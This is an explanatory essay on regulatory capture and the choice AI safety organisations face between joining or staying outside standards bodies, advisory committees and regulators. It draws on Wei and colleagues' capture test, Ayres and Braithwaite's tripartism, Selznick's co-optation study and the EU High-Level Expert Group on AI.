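# Regulatory capture and independence: how AI safety organisations work with standards bodies and regulators

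## What regulatory capture is and where AI rules are written

AI safety organisations are groups, separate from the AI companies, that work to reduce serious harm from AI through research, model evaluation, policy advice or campaigning. Many of them want a say in the rules for AI, and most of them eventually face a version of the same choice. Suppose a committee drafting a technical standard for testing AI models offers a seat to one such organisation, which has eight staff. Companies that build or sell AI hold most of the other seats. They can send several engineers to every meeting, and they know things about their own models that nobody else there does. The organisation could accept and try to get a weak clause strengthened. This would take perhaps half of one person's working year, and the organisation would be listed as a participant whatever the final text contained. Or it could decline,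 remain free to criticise, and leave the clause to the existing members.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence turns a rule, or its enforcement, away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. People who worry about capture also use the phrase loosely, often for any rule that a big company likes, so it helps to have a test.

### A test for capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted a definition of regulatory capture from the social science literature. They call something capture only if the policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry actors caused it by influencing policymakers through a particular mechanism. They list 15 mechanisms, including lobbying, campaign donations and the funding of academics. The bad outcome can be in the text of a rule, its enforcement, or the institution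 behind it, such as an agency without the budget to enforce anything.

If officials write a bad rule without any company involvement, that is an ordinary policy failure, not capture. If companies lobby hard and the rule still serves the public, that isn't capture either. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable because regulators need the expertise.

An industry's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture. Suppose the biggest developers support a law that requires outside testing of large models before release. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who gave several explanations for this kind of support. Some companies may want safety to come first. Others may back regulation for political advantage while a competitor is behaving unpopularly. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that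 they pay little to comply while rivals have to catch up. Even that last motive wouldn't prove capture, since raising rivals to the same standard could be what the public needs. To show capture, a critic would have to name a better rule that was available and trace how company influence kept it out.

The test's weak point is the phrase "public interest". Across 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues collected 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment. Two people can agree on every fact about who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether capture occurred, because one of them ranks innovation higher. The test is therefore better at ruling out accusations than at confirming them. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose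 AI, though many disliked how much influence it had. The interviews took place in early 2024, when no government they discussed was yet enforcing such rules. The sample was small and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

### From Stigler to information and culture

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In this classic version, the industry wants more regulation. Established firms support strict requirements, such as licences, because newcomers will struggle to meet them.

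Dickinson, a law professor, pairs Stigler with the economist Mancur Olson, who explained in 1965 why the firms tend to win. Each regulated firm has a lot at stake in a rule and each member of the public has very little, so the firms organise and the public mostly doesn't. Wei and colleagues cite lobbying figures that fit this explanation. In 2023, industry organisations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI, and 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should write fewer laws aimed at particular technologies and leave AI mostly to general law. But Olson's argument is also a reason to have public interest groups, which can organise on behalf of citizens who won't do it themselves.

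In AI debates, most commentators still use "capture" in Stigler's sense, where firms use regulation to restrict competition. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which industry influence leaves a rule too weak or prevents it altogether. Most of the interviewees worried about this second kind, and only three discussed the first. One of the three, an economist at a US think tank, thought the idea of regulatory barriers to entry didn't apply when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Anyone who takes a committee seat has to watch for requirements that only the largest firms can afford, as well as requirements too weak to affect any firm.

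Two of the mechanisms matter especially for a technical field. Information capture works through control of the volume, complexity or supply of the technical information regulators rely on. In the United States, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's written comments on it, a procedure called notice and comment. An industry can flood the agency with submissions and fill the staff's time with its own view of the problem, without lying. Supply matters as much as volume, because a developer knows more about its model than any official does and can choose which facts to pass on. Experts raised this selective sharing in nine of the 17 interviews. In 15, they raised agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems, metrics and regulatory approaches are discussed. Wei and colleagues class this as information capture too.

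Cultural capture works through social influence and requires no payment or threats. Wei and colleagues take the idea from legal scholar James Kwak, who argued in 2013 that officials more readily adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people in their social circle, or people of higher status. One of their examples is a regulator who regularly plays golf with trade association executives and, after enough conversations about policy, begins to see the industry as the executives do. The regulator may be sincere, which makes the problem hard to detect and harder to forbid. Wei and colleagues propose remedies for most mechanisms of capture, such as disclosure rules or independent funding, but for cultural capture they only call for more research.

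### What a seat is worth

How much this matters to the eight-person organisation depends on the kind of body that made the offer. Three kinds of body write or shape AI rules, and they differ in who takes part, who decides and what legal force the result has.

| Body | Who sits | Who decides | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Officials | The officials, or the political leaders above them | Binding, with powers to investigate and punish |
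| Advisory committee | People whom a government appoints from companies, universities and civil society | Members may vote on their advice, but the regulator decides whether to follow it | None of its own |
| Standards body | Experts, often company employees, who usually take part through a national standards organisation | Experts draft by consensus, and in the European and international bodies the national organisations cast the formal votes | Voluntary, unless a law or a contract gives it force |

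Outsiders have no seat at a regulator, so they reach it through consultations, meetings and complaints, or by going to work there. On an advisory committee, a safety organisation can present its views. On a standards committee, it can work on the text itself, though its expert may have no vote on the final version and will need allies among the national delegations.

Companies can also have strong legal reasons to follow a voluntary standard. In the EU, a product that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Private experts can therefore end up writing what most companies will treat as the law. Wei and colleagues include standards bodies and auditors among the possible targets of capture, and one of their interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing down the AI standards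 bodies. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), a European standard already takes six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four. Such a long process favours organisations that can pay someone to attend throughout.

### The main venues in late 2026

The best-known US venue is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "AI" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact"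 in the US government in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is not a regulator. It helps industry write voluntary standards and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, including those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", although people abroad often describe it as America's AI safety institute.

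NIST also runs a consortium, which is easier for a small organisation to join than the other US body. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption. It has six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security. Some of their output feeds into the international standards system by a route described in NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing. NIST gathers comments and writes as complete a "zero draft" as it can. The draft then goes to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the two big international standards organisations. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and the subcommittee accepts it, the draft enters the usual consensus process,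 where NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor. An organisation that had worked on the zero draft would have to start again in these committees to keep influencing the standard.

Another US process has no seats for outsiders. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified test of the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outsider can catch an error. Developers take part voluntarily.

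Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body inside a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It evaluates models before release and advises ministers, but it makes no rules and has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In November 2026 it judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It also works with its counterparts abroad through a network of ten government members, including the US and the EU. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test companies' models.

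The EU has an actual regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information from these companies and fine them. The law behind the office, the AI Act of 2024, applies only in part so far and takes full effect in 2028, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The AI Office also has advisory bodies around it, including the Act's Advisory Forum. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the forum met on 16 November and elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe for the non-commercial members and one from a Portuguese AI analytics company for the commercial members. This balance is much more even than in the imagined committee, but the forum can only advise.

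The detailed technical requirements come from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations that run a joint committee on AI. In October 2026 the EU officially listed their first harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems, which covers quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). A month later the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The institutions with binding powers in Europe are thus separate from those that draft the standards, and a group with only one person to spare has to choose between them.

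### Money, staff and access

AI safety organisations offer these venues different things. Researchers study how AI systems fail and how to prevent it. Evaluators, such as the British firm Apollo Research, test particular models. An evaluator can be a business without being an AI company, so long as it doesn't build the models it tests. Policy advisers, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, write proposals and brief officials. Campaigners try to move the public and politicians. Many groups do more than one of these. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, campaigns on AI risk and publishes the newsletter in which Uuk follows the AI Act.

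Any AI safety organisation can come to depend on the companies whose conduct it wants to change, most obviously through money. A company can fund research, pay for an evaluation or donate to a think tank. In 10 of the 17 interviews, experts raised what Wei and colleagues call academic capture, in which companies steer research agendas or promote particular researchers, who then influence policymakers. Even if a company attaches no conditions to its money, a director who relies on it for next year's budget can work out which reports the company would dislike.

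Capture can also happen through staff. Wei and colleagues describe a revolving door between government and industry, and the same mechanism can affect organisations outside government. AI companies want to hire the people who can evaluate advanced models, and can usually pay them more than a charity or a ministry can. A researcher who expects to apply to a company next year has a reason to be lenient with it now, and one who has just left a company may still see its problems as its engineers do.

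Access is the route that people outside the field are least likely to think of, and it may be the tightest constraint on evaluators, who can't test a model before release unless its developer shares it. Britain's institute is the clearest case. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it relies on the goodwill of the leading companies. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging from press comparisons with its US counterpart, and it doesn't need company money, but companies can still withhold their models. Campaigners need little access of this kind. Policy advisers need a softer kind, such as early drafts and returned phone calls, and wanting to keep it is one way that co-optation, the absorption of critics by giving them a place inside, can begin.

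An organisation can depend on a government in the same ways. The British institute lost its access in September 2026 because the White House had asked the companies to hold back new models until US agencies finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

CAISSI is closer still to political power. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two unnamed former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. The centre had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Critics feared that the administration might mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre still does some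 work in public. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), though the draft covers methods rather than test results for named companies.

Private groups feel this pull too. When NIST changed the purpose of its consortium, groups that had joined something with "safety" in its name had to sign an amendment accepting the changes or, presumably, give up their places. Replacing company money with public money doesn't remove the problem either. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check the classified cyber tests, because their contracts restrict outside work and so they don't depend on developers' fees. But they would depend on government contracts, many of them from the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

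## The case for taking part

People who favour taking part can accept that a safety organisation will always depend on somebody for money, staff or access. They would still have it join the standards committee, because the committee will publish a standard either way, and companies will do more of the drafting if the organisation stays away.

### The empty chair

Legislators often leave hard decisions to whoever drafts the details. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of the proposed EU AI Act, gives the example of biometric identification, such as face recognition. The proposal required such a system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Somebody then has to decide how many false matches are acceptable, and whether the system may make more of them for some groups than for others. The institute concluded that the Act would in practice pass political choices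 from the EU institutions to the standards bodies, which in theory make only technical ones, and that individual companies would generally make the political choices wherever no standard existed.

ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, raises the same problem in *Ongoing and past projects*. The proposed Act did not define "unwanted bias", so the people writing the standards would have to.

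Most of those people work for companies. They may be sincere and still write rules that suit firms like their own. A participant in the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI said on StandICT.eu, the website of a programme that funds experts to take part in standards work, that if only organisations with compliance teams speak up, "the requirements will quietly assume everyone has one". The participant was mainly worried about small firms, but the same could happen with safety. Engineers who have never looked for deceptive behaviour in a model may not think to require a test for it.

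An organisation can also wait too long to join. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the AI standards. The committee could publish a draft without a further formal vote if the vote at the public enquiry stage was positive. The board also asked the committee to hand the final drafting to small groups of "already active experts". An organisation that had waited to see how the drafts turned out would have had little chance of joining one of these groups.

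### What participants say they gain

Some people concerned about advanced AI argued for standards work well before the AI Act. *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presented international standards as a way to deal with competition that might lead developers to underinvest in safety. If every company has to meet the same standard, being careful is less likely to put a company at a disadvantage.

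James Gealy is head of standardisation at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. According to the OECD's profile *James Gealy*, he supports the work of the European and international AI committees, in particular on the risk management standard meant to support the AI Act. This focus makes sense for an organisation that can't follow everything, since such a standard can determine which risks a company has to look for. SaferAI also sent people to the European committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, which had around 200 registered participants. ETUC reported that SaferAI's people attended as members of national delegations. This brings them closer to the votes than attending as observers would.

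ANEC isn't an AI safety organisation, but it has given a fuller explanation of why it joined. Its first reason is that industry sends the vast majority of the experts who draft AI standards, and civil society needs to correct the balance. The second is that the working groups' decisions about definitions, privacy, accuracy and transparency affect what the AI Act does in practice. The third is that standardisation is becoming more important in EU politics, so civil society groups have reason to learn how it works.

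ANEC wrote this to recruit other groups, so it is better evidence of what participants hope for than of what they get. But ANEC is fairly frank that drafting takes a lot of time and that many organisations have to hire an outside expert. It used a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to set up its own AI task force, with nine consumer experts from eight countries.

Some supporters of standards work within AI safety also worry about how much time it takes. A commenter on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, a forum post about transformative AI, wanted more safety expertise in the standards bodies but warned against using researchers' time carelessly. The commenter suggested that AI labs have dedicated staff who follow the committees and consult researchers only when a draft needs them. One person might do this for many safety organisations.

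### Tripartism

These reasons explain why an organisation might want a seat, but not how one outsider could prevent capture when the companies have most of the staff and information. The best-known attempt to explain that is tripartism, a design in which public interest groups join the regulator and the firm as a third party with real powers. Ayres and Braithwaite first made the argument in the article *Tripartism* (1991) and gave the full version in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

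They start with a game between a regulator and a polluting firm, devised by the political scientist John Scholz. The firm can cooperate, by finding good ways to cut pollution even where no rule demands them, or it can evade. The regulator can be flexible about minor violations or enforce every rule to the letter. Scholz gave these illustrative results for a year:

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
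|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

In a single year, the firm and the regulator face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict. So they end up with 75 tons removed and a $3 million bill, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

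They can escape it if they meet year after year. Each side cooperates until the other stops, then retaliates until the other cooperates again. A firm that evades saves $1 million once, then pays an extra $1 million in every year of retaliation. With Scholz's figures, cooperation is stable if both sides give next year's result more than half the weight of this year's. That weight depends partly on how likely the two are to meet again, so cooperation is easier when the same inspector deals with the same firm for years. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky's study of 96 Australian regulators is consistent with this. Agencies were more likely to avoid prosecuting companies if they regulated few of them in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back and recruited many of their inspectors from that industry.

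These conditions also favour capture. An inspector and a manager who meet regularly can slowly learn whether the other would keep a corrupt bargain, and a bribe is worth more to both if they can repeat it. Capture can also happen without bribes, since most people would rather not spend their working lives in disputes. Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as the weight the regulator gives to the firm's interests. To put Scholz's results in a common unit, suppose that removing 25 tons of pollution is worth $1 million to the public. Then, once the firm's interests make up more than a third of the total weight, the regulator would rather tolerate evasion than punish it, and the firm can evade every year.

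A little sympathy for a firm can be useful, because it stops the regulator from making expensive extra demands when the firm is already cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture". It wouldn't be capture under Wei and colleagues' test, because the public benefits.

The traditional remedies for capture are to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion, but both also make cooperation harder. An institute that tests AI models has a similar problem, because the staff who have worked with a developer longest probably understand its systems best but may also sympathise with it most.

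Ayres and Braithwaite would leave the long relationship in place and give a public interest group three powers:

- The group and all its members can see whatever information the regulator has.
- The group has a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
- The group can sue or prosecute under the law on the same terms as the regulator.

The powers depend on one another. Without the regulator's information, the group can't tell a reasonable concession from a sell-out, and its best strategy may be to attack every deal. With a seat, it can object before the others have settled the matter and suggest a better solution. The right to sue gives the regulator and the firm a reason to listen, because the group can go to court if the regulator lets the firm off. An honest regulator also benefits, because its inspectors can stay on reasonable terms with a firm by explaining that the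 group will take action if they don't impose a penalty.

In their simplest example, workplace safety, an elected union representative accompanies the government inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the inspection, receives the report and can start enforcement action if the inspector doesn't. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction.

Ayres and Braithwaite had mixed evidence on tripartism. In a US programme studied by Joseph Rees, committees of managers and workers settled most safety problems quickly, including problems that no regulation covered. But in serious conflicts, managers insisted on the letter of the rules and sometimes just announced what the rules meant. Scholz later compared 34 US states and found that enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that he measured involvement by the number of complaints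 workers filed, and that workers may complain more because enforcement is already failing. Their reply is fair, but it only removes a piece of evidence against tripartism, and they described their own case for it as purely theoretical.

### What it costs to win over a watchdog

Tripartism is supposed to make capture too expensive, and an example with invented numbers can illustrate when it would. Suppose a lenient rule is worth 10 to a firm, and winning over the regulator costs 4 in lobbyists' salaries, commissioned studies and time spent getting to know officials. The firm would gain 6 overall, so it tries to win the regulator over.

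If there is also a watchdog with all three powers, the firm has to win it over too, or the watchdog will take the matter to court. If this costs another 7, the firm would spend 11 in total and lose 1. It has no reason to spend only the first 4 either, because a captured regulator is of little use while the watchdog can still sue.

But suppose the watchdog gets much of its budget from the firm, and its director is afraid of losing the money. Winning it over now costs only 3. The firm spends 7 in total to gain 10, so capture is profitable again.

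Both watchdogs attend the same meetings and have the same legal powers. Participation protects the public only if the participant is independent, which here means that winning it over costs the firm more than 6. A watchdog that needs access to the firm's models could also be cheap to win over.

Watchdogs also need to be more independent when the stakes are higher. If the lenient rule were worth 100, neither watchdog would deter the firm. This is a problem for AI, where a rule about testing before release could be worth far more to a large developer than a small watchdog's entire budget. Ayres and Braithwaite's best answer is that some people can't be bought. They ask what company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. But they also concede that some capture costs the industry nothing. With cultural capture, the industry could win over a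 watchdog for almost nothing, even one that has never taken a company's money.

### Who guards the guardians?

A firm that can capture a regulator can also try to capture the watchdog. Appointing a second watchdog to oversee the first wouldn't solve this, because the firm could try to capture that one too.

Ayres and Braithwaite borrow their answer from the economics of competition. A market with very few sellers can still have low prices if new sellers could easily enter. Similarly, a public interest group has a reason to stay honest if other groups could take its seat. Members who find out that their leaders have sold out can replace them, or leave and start a rival. This requires information about the deals to reach the members and rival groups as well as the group's representative. Ayres and Braithwaite don't expect most people to read it, but they think it is enough if a few do and occasionally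 make a fuss.

Several groups with the right to sue would raise the cost further, since the firm has to win over all of them. In the invented example, two dependent watchdogs at 3 each would bring the firm's total cost to 10 and its profit to zero, and a third would make capture lose money. This assumes the firm has to pay for each one separately. If all three rely on the same donor and the firm can influence that donor, it may need to pay only once.

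Rivals can maintain the threat of stepping in without sitting on every committee. *Tripartism* describes how the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which one of the paper's two authors headed in the early 1980s, dealt with the national standards association. The federation could fill seats on only about 50 committees at a time. For many others it declined "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes. It trusted the association to warn it when a committee might need a consumer representative, because the association could expect political trouble if the federation found out later. An AI safety organisation with eight staff could do something similar if the standards body believed it might turn up.

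*Responsive regulation and developing economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) generalised the idea. Braithwaite pictured the guardians in a circle, holding one another to account, whereas older theories had put the state at the top as the final guardian.

### A seat without the powers

The most serious objection to using tripartism in this debate is that the seats offered to AI safety organisations don't come with its three powers. ANEC has an unusually good position in European standardisation. It can send a representative to any CEN-CENELEC committee or working group, read the working documents, comment on drafts and submit formal opinions, but it can't vote. The working documents don't include everything a regulator could demand from a developer, such as internal test results, and ANEC's seat doesn't give it a regulator's power to take a company to court. SaferAI's representatives can at most influence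 how their national bodies vote.

So an organisation that accepts one of these seats can't assume it will get the protection Ayres and Braithwaite described. They warned that tripartism fails if there is "no power base and no information base for the weaker party". They also designed it for enforcing laws that legislators had already settled, and they thought a single group would be too narrow a basis for participation in writing rules. The closest equivalent in AI would be a group that could read the safety documents companies send to the European AI Office, join the discussions about them and sue if the office did nothing, which is a much stronger position than a place on a drafting committee.

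Some critics doubt that even the full version would work. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups" seriously enough. *Empowering Stakeholders*, a law article, concludes that such collaboration is likely to be stable only under narrow conditions, including a local issue and interest groups willing to cooperate. Rules for general-purpose AI models are not a local issue, and some AI safety groups think cooperating with the companies is a mistake.

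Supporters of taking part can fall back on a more modest claim, which Ayres and Braithwaite made about committees that write product standards. They thought consumer representatives were unlikely to match the influence of industry's technical experts, but hoped they could be "credible watchdogs". Drafters might take more care with a technically competent outsider in the room, and if they didn't, the outsider could raise the alarm and start a political campaign. The representative wouldn't need a vote or a right to sue, but would have to be free to complain in public and be believed by people outside the committee.

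## The case for staying outside

People who would turn down a committee seat doubt that a member stays free to complain for long. They think the organisation's name makes the committee look respectable, and that the organisation then has a seat to lose if it criticises too much. In return, it can argue about wording with people who can outvote it. They would rather spend their time suing, investigating and campaigning.

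### Co-optation in the Tennessee Valley

The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor farming region. The TVA had powerful enemies, and its leaders promised to work through local institutions instead of running everything from Washington. Selznick called it "co-optation" when an organisation protects itself this way, by bringing people who might threaten it into its leadership or policymaking.

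The TVA shared power with some outsiders but gave others only work. It ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges, whose local agents had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly represented better-off farmers. These interests gained real but informal influence over the agency's decisions. *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) explains that openly yielding to such pressure would have looked illegitimate. Ordinary farmers joined county associations that helped to run fertiliser trials, so they had an official place in the programme but little say over policy. Selznick concluded that formal co-optation often shares out the symbols and burdens of authority "without an actual transfer of power".

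The colleges and their allies changed the TVA. It had planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs and keep them publicly owned, so that the public would gain as the land rose in value. Its own agricultural staff, who shared the colleges' outlook, opposed this, and the TVA cut its purchases back. It also sided with the colleges and the Farm Bureau against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers and conserve soil. In return, the farm interests defended the TVA politically, which helped protect its electricity business.

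The farm interests got most of what they wanted, so this is not a story about tamed critics. An AI safety organisation with a seat on a drafting committee is closer to the county associations, and a company whose staff talk to officials every week is closer to the colleges. The safety organisation could also end up like the TVA itself, which gave up parts of its programme to keep allies it needed.

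The TVA is only one agency, so its history can't show how often this happens. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of that history, puts more weight than Selznick does on the conflicts of the New Deal and on "ruthless domination".

### Europe's expert group on AI

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policy. One of its 52 members was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations in their count for *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members, and found 26 industry representatives, half the group. They found only four experts in ethics and no academic specialist in data protection. The software company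 SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own AI expert, a lobbying association and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They ran workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final guidelines, published in April 2019, contain neither that term nor "non-negotiable". They refer to "concerns", and to "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh and document.

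Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, the IT industry's main lobbying association in Brussels, had made sure the term disappeared. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, so this account comes mostly from people who lost the argument.

The group also dropped a section that AI safety organisations would probably have cared about more. Metzinger and others had written about long-term risks, including AI systems becoming intelligent enough to act independently or develop consciousness. Here the decisive pressure came from academics. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in. The group cut the section to a footnote, which adds that many members considered such risks unrealistic. The group might have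 made the same decision without any company members.

Metzinger called the practice "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. There was at least some delay, since the group stopped discussing possible laws in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger described the guidelines as a compromise he wasn't proud of, but also as the best in the world on the subject.

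Defenders of the group can reply that its work contributed to the AI Act, which is the kind of binding law Metzinger wanted. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the guidelines as part of the European approach that led to the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the Act's preamble cites them. The Act addresses three of the four red lines in some form. It bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine. It doesn't cover the fourth, on autonomous weapons, because it exempts military systems.

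The guidelines can't have contributed much to the Act's bans, because the group had kept those bans out of them. Its second report, in June 2019, is more likely to have had an influence, because it recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. Pachl and the head of Digitaleurope shared responsibility for drafting that report. But members of the European Parliament and outside campaigners also wanted such limits, and the Commission didn't simply adopt the group's advice. In 2020 Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The group probably helped to spread these ideas, but it is much harder to say whether the Act would have been different without it.

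### What a member gives up

The legitimacy argument is that an organisation's name makes the result look better than it is, whatever the organisation said in the meetings. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, a German version of their article, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh asked whether the group's ethicists had only been a fig leaf.

Canadian civil society groups acted on this argument in October 2025. The government had opened a thirty-day consultation, or "national sprint", on its AI strategy. The groups objected to leading survey questions and to a task force without human rights representatives. In an open letter that the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association published as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, they refused to "participate in and validate" the process. They wrote that experts had "had enough" after engaging in good faith with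 a similarly flawed consultation on an earlier AI bill. More than 160 organisations and experts signed, according to the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*.

Most of the signatories were human rights and civil liberties groups, not AI safety organisations, but a safety organisation could refuse for the same reason. The signatories held their own consultation instead, the People's Consultation on AI, which sent the submissions it received to parliamentary committees and government offices.

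The refusal didn't stop the government. It released its strategy on 4 June 2026, the date given in the petition *AI for All?*, and later set up a national AI council. At least some Canadian campaigners still wanted a place inside the process. In October 2026 a new open letter, AI by All's *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, asked for permanent seats on the council.

The legitimacy a refusal withholds depends on who refuses. A little-known eight-person organisation has little to lend, and the committee can give its seat to somebody more agreeable. A group of 160 signatories is harder to replace. Joining and then criticising the result can also work, since journalists listened to Metzinger partly because he had taken part. But he had also praised the guidelines, and anyone defending them could quote that praise.

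Confidentiality is a separate problem. A member who has promised not to discuss drafts may learn that a clause is about to be removed and be unable to warn anyone. The member can even end up less free to speak than an outsider. If a journalist sends both of them a leaked draft, the outsider can publish a criticism the same day, while the member may have to prove that nothing in their criticism came from the committee.

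Metzinger's case shows that membership doesn't have to work like this. In slides for the Parliament dated 19 March 2019, about three weeks before the guidelines came out, he said there were no non-negotiable red lines any more. Under stricter terms he might have had to wait. An organisation that could see the draft only by joining gives up less than it seems to by promising silence, because it had nothing to disclose before. But it still can't campaign on what it learns, which may have been its main reason for wanting to see the draft.

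Staff time is the easiest burden to estimate. A committee that takes half of one person's year uses a sixteenth of the working time of an organisation with eight staff, and three such committees would take almost a fifth. The work also comes in bursts that somebody else schedules. Metzinger's timeline lists five meetings of the expert group between 14 February and 10 April 2019, with redrafting in between. A company with a large policy department can absorb this, but in a small organisation the person who understands the draft is often also needed to write research or brief journalists.

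But work outside takes time too. The Canadian groups had to run a consultation after refusing to answer a survey, and a lawsuit can easily take more staff time than a committee seat. Saving staff time is a good reason to decline a committee with little influence, but not to prefer outside work in general.

The last argument is that members soften their demands to keep their seat. Consensus gives an advantage to members who are prepared to leave, as Dignum and Floridi found when they threatened to withdraw. A member who badly wants to stay can't credibly make that threat. An organisation that has told its donors that the seat is one of its main achievements would have this problem, and might stop proposing things it expects the group to reject, and eventually stop thinking of them as reasonable.

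The expert group is weak evidence for this, because its best-known critics didn't soften even though its text did. When the guidelines appeared, Metzinger and Pachl both said that Europe needed binding rules. Metzinger still supported the wider European project, and told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German academic magazine, that its basic idea was exactly right. Softening is hard to detect in any case, because outsiders don't see the demands a member decided not to make. Members also sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as learning from an engineer that a test they wanted doesn't work.

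### Separating regulators from the industry

The four arguments concern what happens to the organisation. Another argument for staying outside is that governments and companies are already so entangled that one more seat for civil society won't make much difference. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent support for this view.

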